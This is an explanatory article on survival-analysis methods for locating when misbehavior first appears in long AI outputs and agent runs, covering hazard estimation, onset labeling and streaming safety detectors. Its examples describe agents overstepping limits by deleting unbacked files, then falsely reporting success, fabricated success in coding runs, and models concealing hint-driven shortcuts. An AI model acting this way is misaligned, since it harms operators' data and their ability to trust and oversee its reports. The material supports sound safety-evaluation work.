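# When Misbehavior First Appears in Long AI Outputs and Agent Runs: Time-to-Event Methods

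## Why the position of a failure matters, and the statistics of waiting times

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how long events take to happen. Medical researchers use it to study death and relapse, and engineers use it to study machine breakdowns. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups applied it to large language models. In safety work, the event is some kind of misbehavior, such as a dangerous instruction, a lie or an unauthorized action. The onset is the position in an output or run where misbehavior, under a stated definition, first appears. The waiting time is the amount of text or the number of actions before the onset.

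Most safety tests mark each answer or run as a pass or a fail and report the share that failed, but not when the failures began. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, reviewed benchmarks that test whether an AI agent oversteps the limits its operator has set. The benchmarks gave failure rates within a fixed run length, and none gave the rate by attempt number, so readers can't tell whether agents failed at once or near the end.

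### Tokens, turns, steps and trajectories

A language model writes one token, or word fragment, at a time. Each token depends on all the text before it, so a long answer can start harmlessly and turn harmful several hundred tokens later. A turn is one user message and the model's reply.

An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that works in a loop. It writes something, calls a tool, reads the result and continues. Each action or message by the agent is a step. A single turn can contain dozens of steps, and a single step can contain thousands of tokens, so the position of a failure is ambiguous without its unit.

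An agent's trajectory is the full ordered record of its run, including its messages, reasoning, tool calls and results. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. A flight-booking agent may end by writing that it has booked the flight, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. The outcome is the right thing to grade for many purposes, but it carries no information about order, so finding the onset of a failure requires examining the trajectory. Order also matters in practice because, as Anthropic points out, agents change their environment as they work and mistakes can compound.

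### The same failure rate at different positions

Suppose a tester runs two agents, A and B, 100 times each on fifty-step tasks. Each agent misbehaves in 20 of its runs. In those runs, A first misbehaves at step 1 and B at step 41. If each full run is scored as pass or fail, both agents have a failure rate of 20%. If the tester stops every run after ten steps to save money, A's measured failure rate is still 20%, but B's is zero.

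The two agents need different precautions. A developer can find A's failures with a short test and perhaps block them with a check on the first action. Any short test would miss B's failures, which would appear in real use, possibly after the user has stopped watching. But whoever supervises B has forty steps in which to notice that something is going wrong.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, make the same criticism of conversation tests. They argue that an aggregate score cannot distinguish a model that falters under the first mild pressure from one that stays consistent for many turns and then degrades. They give the example of a medical assistant that begins with accurate information and gradually changes its recommendations as the user keeps questioning it. They tested nine models on questions the models had first answered correctly, followed up with up to eight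 hostile prompts, and recorded the turn at which each model first gave an inconsistent answer.

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), which describes an automated system for testing agents, shows how much a short test can miss. It analyzes 170 runs that a judge had labeled unsafe, spread over twelve models. In 93 of them (54.7%), the earliest unsafe behavior came within the model's first two turns. A test that stopped after two turns would have missed the other 77.

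These numbers cover only the 170 unsafe runs, so they cannot show whether the danger is greatest at the start. To see whether risk rises or falls, we need the number of runs that were still safe at each position as well as the number that failed there. Suppose 100 runs begin, 10 fail at turn 1, and 9 of the remaining 90 fail at turn 2. Fewer runs fail at turn 2, but the risk to a run that is still safe is 10% both times.

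### Hazard and survival

Survival analysis builds that denominator into its basic quantity. Let T be the position of the onset. The hazard at position t is the probability that the first failure happens there, given that none has happened before:

h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t)

The risk set at position t consists of the runs that reach t without having failed or ended. Agent B's hazard is zero at each of the first 40 steps and 0.2 at step 41.

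The survival function S(t) is the probability that no failure has happened up to and including position t. A run that is safe through step 3 must have got past step 1, then step 2, then step 3, so the survival function is a product:

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

Small hazards add up quickly under this rule. With a constant hazard of 1% per step, the chance of at least one failure is just under 10% after ten steps and nearly 40% after fifty.

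*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) reports an experiment based on the marshmallow test, in which psychologists offer a child one treat now or two for waiting. At each of twenty steps, an agent could take a small reward, which ended the run, or hold out for a larger one. Over 84,540 runs, 17.6% took the early reward, including 6.2% that took it at the first step. Survival was therefore about 0.94 after step 1 and 0.82 at the end. If the remaining failures were spread evenly over the other nineteen steps, the hazard would average about 0.7% per step, a ninth of the hazard at step 1. Taking the early reward is hardly misbehavior, but the example shows that an overall failure rate doesn't reveal how much the risk differs between the first step and later ones.

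### The Kaplan–Meier estimator, worked by hand

Because real runs stop at different points, one can't estimate S(t) simply by counting the runs that were still safe after t. A run is censored when observation ends before any failure has appeared, so the onset, if there is one, comes later. Competing risks are other events, such as finishing the task, that end the run and make the failure of interest impossible.

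The Kaplan–Meier estimator handles censored runs by using each of them for as long as it lasted. At every position where a failure occurs, one divides the number of failures d by the number of runs in the risk set r. That fraction is the estimated hazard. Subtracting it from one gives the estimated chance of getting past that position, and multiplying these chances together gives the survival curve:

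Estimated S(t) = the product of (1 − d/r) over all positions up to t at which a failure occurred

Suppose a tester starts ten runs that can each last up to six steps. Two fail at step 2. The tester stops two others after step 3, before either has failed. One fails at step 5, and the other five finish step 6 without failing.

| Step | Runs at risk | First failures | Estimated hazard | Estimated survival after the step |
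|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 2/10 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 1/6 | 0.8 × 5/6 = 0.667 |
| 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.667 |

The two stopped runs are in the risk set at step 3, because they were observed completing that step without failing, and they leave it at step 4. The failure at step 5 is therefore one out of six runs still at risk. The estimated probability of failing within six steps is 1 − 0.667, or 33%, whereas the raw share of runs with a failure is three in ten, or 30%.

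The extra three points come from the stopped runs. The raw share treats them as if they had stayed safe through step 6, which nobody observed. Ørnulf Borgan's encyclopedia entry *Kaplan–Meier Estimator* describes a procedure by the statistician Bradley Efron that shows how their weight is redistributed. Each of the ten runs starts with a weight of 0.1. When the two runs stop, their combined weight of 0.2 is split equally among the six that continue, so each of those now counts for 0.133. Adding up the failures gives 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.133, which is again 33%. The procedure shows that the estimate assumes the stopped runs would have fared like the ones that continued.

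With only ten runs, the 95% interval for the failure probability is about 12% to 73%, using the standard variance formula and one of the confidence intervals that Borgan recommends for small samples. The difference between 30% and 33% is trivial here compared with that noise. The curve also stops at step 6, and the five surviving runs might all have failed at step 7 or never failed at all.

The method is named after Kaplan and Meier (1958), who had in mind patients after an operation and vacuum tubes on a test bench when they wrote *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations*. They called it the product-limit estimate and noted that Böhmer had proposed it in 1912 but later authors had lost sight of it. They had worked on the problem separately and, according to *Edward L. Kaplan and the Kaplan-Meier Survival Curve* (2018), merged their manuscripts on the advice of the journal's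 editor. They also gave a warning that applies to testing agents over a limited number of steps. If half of a sample dies on the first day and the other half is alive after 1,000 days, they wrote, one should report 50% survival at 1,000 days and make no claim about survival forever.

### Regression and the restricted mean

A Kaplan–Meier curve describes one group of runs. *Regression Models and Life-Tables* (Cox, 1972) presents an extension of Kaplan and Meier's work that relates survival to each individual's characteristics. In Cox's model, everyone shares a baseline hazard, which may have any shape over time, and each characteristic multiplies it by a constant factor. This version assumes continuous time, in which two failures rarely coincide. For data with many ties, Cox proposed a logistic form, which suits agent runs because many can fail at the same step. *It's About Time* (Singer and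 Willett, 1993) later made the case for discrete-time methods to education researchers, using the career records of 3,941 special educators.

Discrete-time hazard regression starts from a table with one row for every step of every run, up to the step where the run failed or observation ended. Each row holds the step number, the characteristics of the run, and a 1 if the first failure happened at that step or a 0 if it did not. The ten runs above make 45 rows, three of them with a 1. An ordinary logistic regression on these rows fits log[h/(1 − h)] = α(t) + βx, where α(t) is a separate baseline for each step, x is a characteristic such as the model or the prompt, and β is the shift in the log-odds of failure that goes with it. Without any x, the fitted hazards are the 2/10 and 1/6 of the worked example. Suresh, Severn and Ghosh (2022) explain in *Survival prediction models* that the likelihood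 of the survival data has the same algebraic form as that of independent yes-or-no trials, so standard software gives the right estimates without assuming that the rows of a run are independent. Bogdanov and colleagues fitted such a model to their marshmallow data and found that, at any given step, the odds of taking the reward were 8.65 times as high for agents playing a child as for agents playing an adult. A single β forces that ratio to be the same at every step, which keeps the hazards of two groups from crossing. Because agent A's hazard is higher at step 1 and agent B's is higher at step 41, a regression describing them needs an effect that changes with the step.

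Restricted mean survival time is the average time to failure up to a chosen horizon L, with any run that lasts beyond L counted as exactly L. It avoids the difficulty because it is not a ratio of hazards. It equals the area under the survival curve from zero to L. Kaplan and Meier described it as the "mean life limited to a time L" and credited the idea to the statistician J. O. Irwin. Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, recommended it for clinical trials as an alternative to the hazard ratio, because recent trials had shown that a constant ratio could not be assumed. In the worked example, the area up to step 6 is 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.667, or about 5.1 steps out of 6. Over fifty steps, agent A has a restricted mean of 40.2 and agent B has 48.2, although both end with a survival of 0.8. The result depends on L. With a horizon of ten steps, the restricted means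 are 8.2 and 10. Kaplan and Meier advised reporting the proportion that survives to L alongside the mean. Both numbers are needed here, because the two agents have the same proportion and their means don't show that they fail equally often.

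## What counts as the first misbehavior

The formulas above take T, the position of the onset, as known. To find T, someone has to read the run and decide where the misbehavior began, and careful readers can pick different steps.

Suppose an administrator asks an agent to free space on a shared server and tells it to delete only files that have a backup. At step 4 the agent misreads the rule and takes it to cover only recent files. At step 9 it plans around the rule by choosing old files. At step 15 it deletes 200 of them, some with no backup. At step 20 it reports that every file it deleted had a backup. The onset of this failure could be any of the four steps:

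| Notion of onset | Meaning | Step in the example |
|---|---|---|
| First visible violation | The first act in the record that breaks a stated rule | 15 |
| Decisive error | The earliest step whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success | 4 |
| Point of commitment | The step after which a bad outcome has become very likely | 9, if the agent nearly always carries out such a plan |
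| Detection | The moment a reviewer or detector notices | 20, if the reviewer first compares the final report with the log |

The first visible violation is the easiest to label, because a reader needs only the rules and the record up to that step. The label still depends on what the reader can see, since someone with access to the agent's reasoning might count the plan at step 9. Finding the first violation inside a single long answer requires safety labels on individual tokens, which the next section covers. The decisive error exists only in runs that failed, so decisive errors alone aren't enough to estimate a hazard. Detection depends on the reviewer as much as on the agent. If the administrator installs a monitor that checks every delete command against the list of backups, detection moves from step 20 to step 15, although the agent behaves as before.

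The choice of which event counts as the first misbehavior makes a large difference in real data. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) labeled 1,184 failed runs of coding agents on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The median run lasted 27 steps. The median decisive error came at step 7, the median point at which a run became unrecoverable at about step 12, and the median first observable sign of trouble at about step 16. In one run, a command to enter a project folder failed silently at step 2, and the agent built a whole website in the wrong place. The first error message came at step 23.

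The median window for recovery was a single step, and 39% of the runs had no window. The five-step gap between the medians at steps 7 and 12 doesn't measure this window, because the difference between two medians need not equal the median difference. The annotators used "unrecoverable" for the point after which they saw no successful recovery, so a run in which the agent could easily have recovered, but didn't, also counts as unrecoverable. Estimating how likely recovery was requires running the agent again from that point.

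### Omission, drift and concealment

Some misbehavior has no obvious first step. Suppose the agent reports at step 20 that it has freed 40 gigabytes but doesn't mention the missing backups. The report is true, but the omission makes it deceptive. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes an error detector that drops a suspected error unless it can quote both the mistaken text and the instruction or earlier fact that the text contradicts. This protects against imaginary errors, but an omission has no mistaken text to quote. Labelers therefore have to decide beforehand which facts the agent must disclose and when. The onset is the first message that lacks a required fact. In this example, the onset is step 17 if the agent owed the administrator a status update then and left out the backups, or step 20 if it owed only a final report.

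Deciding when gradual drift off task begins requires a threshold. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix one file, and at six successive steps 5%, 10%, 30%, 20%, 40% and 60% of its edits fall outside that file. The drift begins at the third step if the threshold is 25%, and at the sixth if it is 50%. A stricter rule requires the share to stay above 25% for the rest of the run, which puts the onset at the fifth step. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) applies a similar rule to correct answers, counting a model as committed only from the point after which all its answers are correct. Such a rule ignores brief excursions, but a live monitor couldn't use it, because at the third step nobody can know that the share will fall back to 20%.

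Annotators can also mark a range of steps. In *Fine-MFA* (2026), which concerns agents that work with images and text, they mark the source of each error as an interval. Survival analysis can use these intervals directly, so the exact step isn't needed. If the onset lies somewhere in steps a to b, the run contributes the probability S(a − 1) − S(b) to the likelihood.

When an agent overreaches and then conceals it, the overreach and the concealment are separate events, each with its own onset. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. It scores overreach and deception separately, and 25 of the cases involve both. (METR chose incidents that were interesting or well described, so these counts can't be used to estimate how often the two occur together.) In the server example,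 the overreach begins with the deletion at step 15 and the deception with the false report at step 20. A single label for "first misbehavior" would record only the deletion.

The two events also need different risk sets. Every run is at risk of overreach from step 1, but an agent can conceal an overreach only after committing it. The risk set for concealment should therefore contain only runs in which the agent has already overreached, with the clock starting at the overreach. Otherwise the hazard of concealment will look low early in a run because few agents have overreached yet. Fabricated success in coding runs follows a similar pattern. Zhao and colleagues found it in 26% of the failed runs, and in 84% of cases it began at or after the point where the run became unrecoverable.

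### The decisive error and the Who&When benchmark

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the decisive error its formal definition. Let τ be a run, and let Z(τ) be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Suppose agent i makes a mistake at step t. Keep everything before t unchanged, replace the mistake with a correct action, and adjust the later actions so that they are correct as well. Call the resulting run τ(i,t). The mistake is decisive if this turns a failure into a success:

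Δ(i,t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0, and Δ(i,t) = 0 otherwise

Several mistakes in one run can pass this test, and the decisive error is the earliest of them. In the server example, a correction at step 4, 9 or 15 would save the files, so the decisive error is at step 4. A correction at step 20 would make the report honest but wouldn't restore the files.

Read literally, the definition can count a harmless error as decisive. Suppose the agent also miscounts some folders at step 2, and nothing depends on the count. Correcting the count and every later action would make the run succeed, so the miscount would qualify as decisive. Annotators have to use their judgment to exclude the many such cases. In a sample of 50 failed runs, Qi and colleagues counted 381 errors, or 7.6 per run. Each run had one critical error. Of the other errors, the agents later repaired 62%, and another 7% had no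 effect.

The definition in *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) handles this better. It picks out the smallest set of steps whose correction would be enough for the run to succeed, with later steps only adapting to the corrected state. Correcting the miscount would leave the misreading at step 4, so the run would still fail. The set can contain more than one step. If the agent had separately emailed a password to a stranger at step 12, no single correction would rescue the run.

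Zhang and colleagues also built Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems working on research questions. An algorithm assembled the agent teams for 126 runs, which have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-crafted system, and have between 5 and 130 steps. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total marking the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run.

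The researchers then asked GPT-4o to find the same steps in three ways: by reading the whole run at once, by judging one step after another until it found a mistake, or by repeatedly choosing which half of the run contained the mistake. When the model did not have the correct answer to the research question, judging step by step worked best on the hand-crafted runs, finding the exact step 8.77% of the time, against 4.16% for random guessing. On the short algorithm-generated runs, none of the three methods beat random guessing without the answer. A combination of two methods raised the hand-crafted figure to 12.28%, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 reached 13.79%. When GPT-4o read the whole run at once, it came within five steps of the label in 43% of the hand-crafted runs.

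Results improved considerably in 2026. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used the internal activations of a model with only nine billion parameters. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simply prompted recent large models.

| Method | Exact step, hand-crafted runs | Exact step, algorithm-generated runs |
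|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, step by step (Zhang and colleagues) | 8.77% | 15.31% |
| FALAT, best configurations (Rafi and colleagues) | 29.1% | 46.0% |
| Activations of a 9B model (Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues) | 34.48% | 47.62% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted (Zheng and colleagues) | 35.71% | 52.38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, prompted (Zheng and colleagues) | 39.29% | 46.03% |

The best hand-crafted result is thus more than four times the original 8.77%, but the ranking at the top means little because the top two models appear to be only one run apart. Zheng and colleagues' hand-crafted percentages are all multiples of 1/28, so Opus 4.8 apparently found the step in 11 of 28 runs and GPT-5.6 Terra in 10. Long runs remain hard. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) traced how each step used information from earlier ones and reached 52.7% on all 184 runs, but only 17.2% on those with 33 steps or more.

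Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues explain that automated methods tend to place the failure too late because of what they call downstream contamination. After an error, the agent works from a corrupted record, and its later steps often look worse than the error itself. For example, a plausible but wrong tool setting can lead to a string of error messages and failed retries, and a method that scores each step separately will then pick one of the retries instead of the wrong setting.

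The labels themselves may also account for some of the disagreement. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude read 88 of the Who&When runs in full and record the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. In 37 of them, this fault came before the step that the human experts had marked as decisive. The two definitions differ somewhat, and the model's annotations may be wrong. But a plain text search, which involved no annotation, found that in 26 of the 58 hand-crafted runs, the model provider's content filter had stopped the agent in charge, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The benchmark has no label for this kind of failure.

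When decisive errors occur also depends on the task. In the Terminal-Bench runs, they typically came in the first quarter of the run. Qi and colleagues labeled 486 failed runs from customer-service and programming tasks and found that the critical error often came in the middle or later, because those agents spent many steps gathering information before deciding anything. A curve of decisive errors from one benchmark therefore can't be taken to describe agents in general.

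### Estimating the point of commitment by resampling

Identifying the decisive error requires someone to imagine a correction. A tester can measure the point of commitment by experiment, because a language model can continue the same text many times with different results. The tester cuts the record after step t, lets the agent continue from there 100 times, and counts how many continuations end badly. Repeating this for every t gives a curve of the probability of a bad outcome.

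For the server agent, suppose that 5 of 100 continuations from the end of step 3 delete files without a backup. From step 4 the number is 40, and from step 9 it is 90. If "very likely" means at least 80%, the agent became committed at step 9. If it means at least 30%, the agent became committed at step 4, so a report has to give the threshold. It should also give the number of continuations, because a share of 90% has a standard error of 3 percentage points with 100 continuations and 13 points with five.

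Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, measured how GPT-3.5's likely final answer changed from token to token. They started from one answer to each question. At every position, they tried each alternative token with a probability of at least 5%, generated 30 continuations from it, and recorded the final answers. For one question about an actress, the correct name was the most likely final answer until token 34, where the model wrote a wrong name. Nearly all continuations from then on ended with that wrong name. A statistical test for abrupt changes found at least one in 63% of the texts for a task about joining the last letters of names, and none in the texts for a task about coin flips. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so these rates are of historical interest, but the method works with any model. Its drawback is that it used about a million tokens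 for each text analyzed.

They also computed a survival function, but for a different event. A "failure" at a token means that the model could have sampled an alternative there that would have changed the distribution of final answers by more than a set amount. This measures how fragile a text is, not whether the model misbehaved. The formula in their paper also appears to contain an error, since it subtracts the product of the hazards from one. With a hazard of 10% at each of two tokens, that gives 0.99, while the chance of getting past both is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. Their plotted curves fall along the text, as they would under the usual formula.

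Stopping the model partway through its reasoning and demanding an answer at once takes less compute, but *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) shows formally that this measures something else. Let F(t) be everything the model has generated up to step t, and let Y be 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The probability that an answer demanded at step t is correct can differ from Φ(t) = E[Y | F(t)], the probability that the final answer will be correct, because the model may still change its answer. The point of commitment depends on the second probability, with a bad outcome in place of a correct answer. (The section on why safety training concentrates on the first tokens uses the same quantity, with expected harm as the outcome.) For agents, the two probabilities can differ greatly. If the tester stops the server agent after step 9 and demands a final report,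 no files are missing, although 90 of 100 continuations would have deleted some.

Studies that make models answer before they finish reasoning differ on when models settle on an answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that reasoning models often switch to a stable, confident answer in a single step, well before their reasoning ends. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had a model choose moves in a small grid world. Its preferred move changed six times on average and settled gradually, about halfway through the reasoning. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, models mostly committed stably to the right answer near the end. These studies used different tasks and definitions of "settled", so they don't provide a general rule about where to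 look.

*Self-Commitment Latency* (2026) studies something closer to misbehavior. It applies the technique to models whose prompts contain a hint at the answer, to see whether they settle on it early and then write reasoning that conceals the shortcut. The model is made to answer five times every 30 tokens, so the estimated probability can change only in steps of 0.2, and the position where the model settles on an answer is uncertain by up to 30 tokens even before sampling error.

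Regenerating a single step can also show whether that step mattered. If the server agent writes much the same plan every time the tester regenerates step 9, it had already committed to that plan before step 9. *Thought Branches* (2025) similarly uses repeated resampling to measure how resilient individual sentences of a model's reasoning are.

With agents, the tester has to restore the environment as well as the text. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent cannot go back and try again after an irreversible action, such as sending an email or deleting a file. The server experiment therefore needs a copy of the server for every continuation. In the robot method described in *RESCUE* (2026), researchers restore a saved state and run four continuations from it, or sixteen if the result is close to the dividing line. They also check that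 a restored run with the randomness switched off repeats the original. Without that check, a difference between continuations might come from a faulty restoration.

*PIVOT* (2026) gives evidence that one step can matter a great deal. Researchers restored failed runs of a small vision-language model at a step that an algorithm had identified as pivotal, then let the model try again. This improved the results, but the improvement collapsed in all five environments when they restored the runs one step later.

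### Disagreement and labeling error

Annotators agree fairly well on the step, but far from perfectly. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three experienced developers labeled failed runs of multi-agent systems. Before they discussed their labels, their agreement was 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the decisive step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Qi and colleagues measured agreement of 0.91 on customer-service runs, which averaged 29 steps, and 0.67 on programming runs, which averaged 120. At least two of their three annotators chose the same label for 98% of the customer-service runs and 92% of the programming runs.

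Zhao and colleagues report the highest agreement, at least 0.94 for all three of their time points. But both annotators of each run started from the same draft, written by Claude Opus 4.6, which may account for some of that agreement. The Who&When experts worked without such drafts and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. They discussed the doubtful cases until everyone agreed, so the final labels don't show how much their first answers differed. Rules for doubtful cases can also bias the onset. In *CodeTracer* (2026), annotators mark an ambiguous step as incorrect, which tends to move the onset earlier.

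Reviewer error that depends on position in a run changes the shape of an onset curve, while disagreement that is uniform across the run mostly blurs it. Human and automated reviewers both tend to miss more in long transcripts. Suppose 1,000 runs of 40 steps have a true hazard of 2% at every step. A reviewer catches 90% of the failures that begin in the first 20 steps and 60% of those that begin later, and marks all other runs as safe throughout.

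| Step | Runs truly at risk | New failures | Failures the reviewer catches | Runs apparently at risk | Apparent hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 20.0 | 18.0 | 1,000 | 1.8% |
| 21 | 668 | 13.4 | 8.0 | 701 | 1.1% |
| 40 | 455 | 9.1 | 5.5 | 573 | 1.0% |

The risk is constant, but the labels make it appear to fall by almost half. Missed failures lower the numerator of the estimated risk, and they also raise the denominator because the reviewer still counts those runs as safe. By the end, 55% of the runs have failed, but the reviewer has labeled only 43% as failures. The apparent decline is therefore not evidence that agents become safer after a good start.

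Dating failures too late instead makes early risk look like late risk. Suppose 20 of 100 runs fail at step 2 and no others fail. If downstream contamination leads a labeling method to place half of these failures at step 6, the hazard at step 2 appears to be 10% instead of 20%. The hazard at step 6 appears to be 10 out of the 90 remaining runs, or 11%, when it is actually zero.

Correcting for missed failures requires knowing how the reviewer's error rate varies with position. A second, more careful reading of a random sample can provide an estimate, provided the sample includes runs the first reviewer marked as safe. In the example, dividing the 8.0 failures caught at step 21 by 0.6 recovers the true 13.4, and the same correction at earlier steps recovers the true number of runs at risk, 668. One can also plant errors at known positions and count how many the reviewer finds, but planted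 errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. Deng and colleagues' method found the exact step in 80.3% of 300 text runs from Who&When Pro, a later benchmark built with planted errors, compared with 52.7% on the original Who&When.

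## Finding the onset inside a single long response

Most evidence on where harm begins within a response comes from developers of streaming guardrails, detectors that check a response as the model writes it so that the operator can stop it before the user sees the harmful part. Developers need to know where the harm begins to train and test these detectors, but most safety datasets have only one label per response. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts from such labels and refines token-level training targets step by step. Other groups label individual tokens, sentences or prefixes (the text written up to a given point).

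### Token, sentence and prefix labels

In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) produced token labels for FineHarm, a dataset of 29,000 prompts with responses. They had a language model judge each sentence, then marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives in every harmful sentence as harmful. The labels are attached to words, but the model judged only whole sentences. They had first tried asking a strong language model to pick out the harmful words, and looking for words whose probability differed greatly between an uncensored model and its safety-trained version, but neither method gave reasonable labels. According to Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), a manual check of FineHarm found substantial noise in the token labels, and a single token often has no stable safety label outside its context.

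*SentGuard* (2026) similarly argues for labeling sentences, because a detector that judges every token works on fragments of meaning and its decisions are unstable. Its benchmark, StreamSafe, has a label for each sentence and covers eight categories of harm. But sentence labels can miss harm that builds up across sentences. If a response names one ingredient of a poison in each of three sentences, each sentence may be harmless by itself.

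Prefix labels handle that case. For its benchmark SingStreamBench, Ant Group split each response into sentences and had the language model Kimi-K2.6 judge the text up to the end of each sentence. Labeling stopped at the first "unsafe" verdict, and the onset was the start of the sentence just added. In the poison example, the onset would be the start of the sentence that completes the recipe.

Alibaba trained Qwen3Guard-Stream on another kind of prefix label. Its developers sampled several continuations from every prefix, picked the earliest prefix whose continuations were mostly unsafe, and had a language model confirm the choice. The end of that prefix is close to the point of commitment described in the previous section, and it can come before any harmful text.

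The rules give different results for a response that opens with a refusal and then complies. Suppose a user asks how to steal a car, and the model writes: "I can't help you steal a car. Stealing is a crime. Thieves usually do it as follows. First, they wedge open the door." The model then gives the remaining steps.

| Labeling rule | Onset | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the whole-response label to every token | Word 1 | The response as a whole is unsafe |
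| Sample continuations from each prefix | About word 17 | After "as follows", most continuations give the steps |
| Judge each sentence | Word 18 | The fourth sentence is the first to contain a step |
| Judge each growing prefix | Word 18 | The fourth sentence makes the text so far unsafe |
| Mark content words in harmful sentences | Word 20 | "Wedge" is the first noun, verb or adjective in that sentence |

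A stricter judge might already object to the third sentence, which would move the last three onsets to its start at word 12. Copying the whole-response label to every token causes a much larger error when the safe opening is long. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) defines the onset as the first character of the earliest span that makes the response unsafe. It explicitly applies this definition to refusals that turn into compliance, placing the onset where the procedure begins. But its multilingual detector had only whole-response labels for training, so it was trained to treat every unsafe response as unsafe from the first token.

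### Conflicting evidence on how early harm begins

*Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used the language model Kimi-K2 to find the first harmful word in each response. That word was among the first ten in only 1.25% of samples and came well after them in most of the others, so the researchers concluded that harm typically follows a harmless stretch. By contrast, Ant Group reports that most unsafe responses in existing safety datasets turn harmful near the start, but gives no figure. Lenin and colleagues report that 141,599 of the 144,721 unsafe responses in their first training corpus (97.8%) were harmful from the first token.

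Part of the conflict comes from measuring position in words versus as a percentage of the response. Ten words barely cover the refusal in the car example. In an 800-word response, a harmful word at position 40 comes after the first ten words but within the first 5% of the text. The Kelp figure is therefore compatible with Ant Group's statement.

The Kelp figure also doesn't show that the opening is safer per word than the rest of the response. Ten words are 1.25% of 800, so if onsets were spread evenly over the first 800 words, 1.25% of them would fall in the first ten. Li, Wu and colleagues used the count to check their training method's assumption that the first ten tokens of every response are safe. The count is reassuring for that purpose, but a detector trained this way can't provide independent evidence that harm begins late.

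The difference in units cannot explain HaloGuard's 97.8%, which refers to the first token. The labeling rule matters here. If a harmful answer opens with "Begin by collecting the following items from your kitchen and garage" and then lists them, the harmful span starts at the first character under HaloGuard's definition. A search for the first harmful word would probably stop at the first item on the list, which is word 12 or later.

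The responses also came from different kinds of models. Lenin and colleagues took their compliant harmful answers from models with reduced safety training, which tend to start answering immediately. The Kelp responses came from ten ordinary instruction-tuned models, such as Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. One Kelp response opened with a disclaimer that the exercise was hypothetical and defensive, and only later explained how to find a system's weaknesses and reach customer data. Safety training that acts mainly on the first few tokens, known as shallow alignment, would produce many responses like this.

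The labeling rule and the choice of models probably both contribute, but we can't tell how much each contributes because each team applied its own rule to its own responses. Applying both rules to the same responses, and reporting each onset in words and as a fraction of the response's length, would settle the question.

Harmful words in FineHarm are spread roughly evenly over the responses, but this is quite consistent with an early onset, because the spread includes all harmful words, not just the first in each response. In harmful responses to harmful prompts, 46% of sentences were harmful, and the average response had 21 sentences. If each sentence independently had a 46% chance of being harmful, 71% of responses would have a harmful sentence among the first two. Harmful sentences probably cluster, which would lower that share.

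These figures describe only harmful responses, so they are not hazards. In one part of the Kelp data, Qwen3-8B gave 7,771 harmful responses to 37,934 prompts. If the 1.25% applied there, about 97 responses would turn harmful within the first ten words. That is 0.26% of all responses, which estimates the risk over those ten words.

Benchmarks with constructed onsets can't show where onsets naturally occur either. SingStreamBench has 210 manually verified samples, and a larger version has 2,428. The samples fall into six tiers, some of which add a safe refusal, a disclaimer or answers to harmless questions. In HaloGuard's second training corpus, 51.2% of unsafe responses turn harmful partway through because the developers generated the safe opening and the harmful continuation separately. The exact onset is therefore known, which is useful for testing a detector, but its position reflects the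 developers' design.

### Detectors that react before the onset

If a detector reacted exactly when harm began, its first interventions could serve as onset labels for a large corpus. *NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how close detectors come to this, using 300 responses sampled from safety benchmarks and chosen because the unsafe part was easy to locate. Human annotators marked the tokens with explicitly harmful content, and the first marked token was the onset. The paper compared these onsets with the points where detectors first intervened, both measured as a share of the response's length.

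Two detectors trained on token labels, Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream and the detector built on FineHarm, systematically intervened before the onsets that humans marked. The researchers' own detector, which reads features inside an existing whole-response classifier and needs no token labels, intervened at points whose distribution closely matched that of the human onsets. Similar distributions don't prove that it was right about individual responses, because early reactions to some responses can offset late reactions to others. Because the test used clear cases, it also doesn't show how any of the detectors would do when harm builds up gradually.

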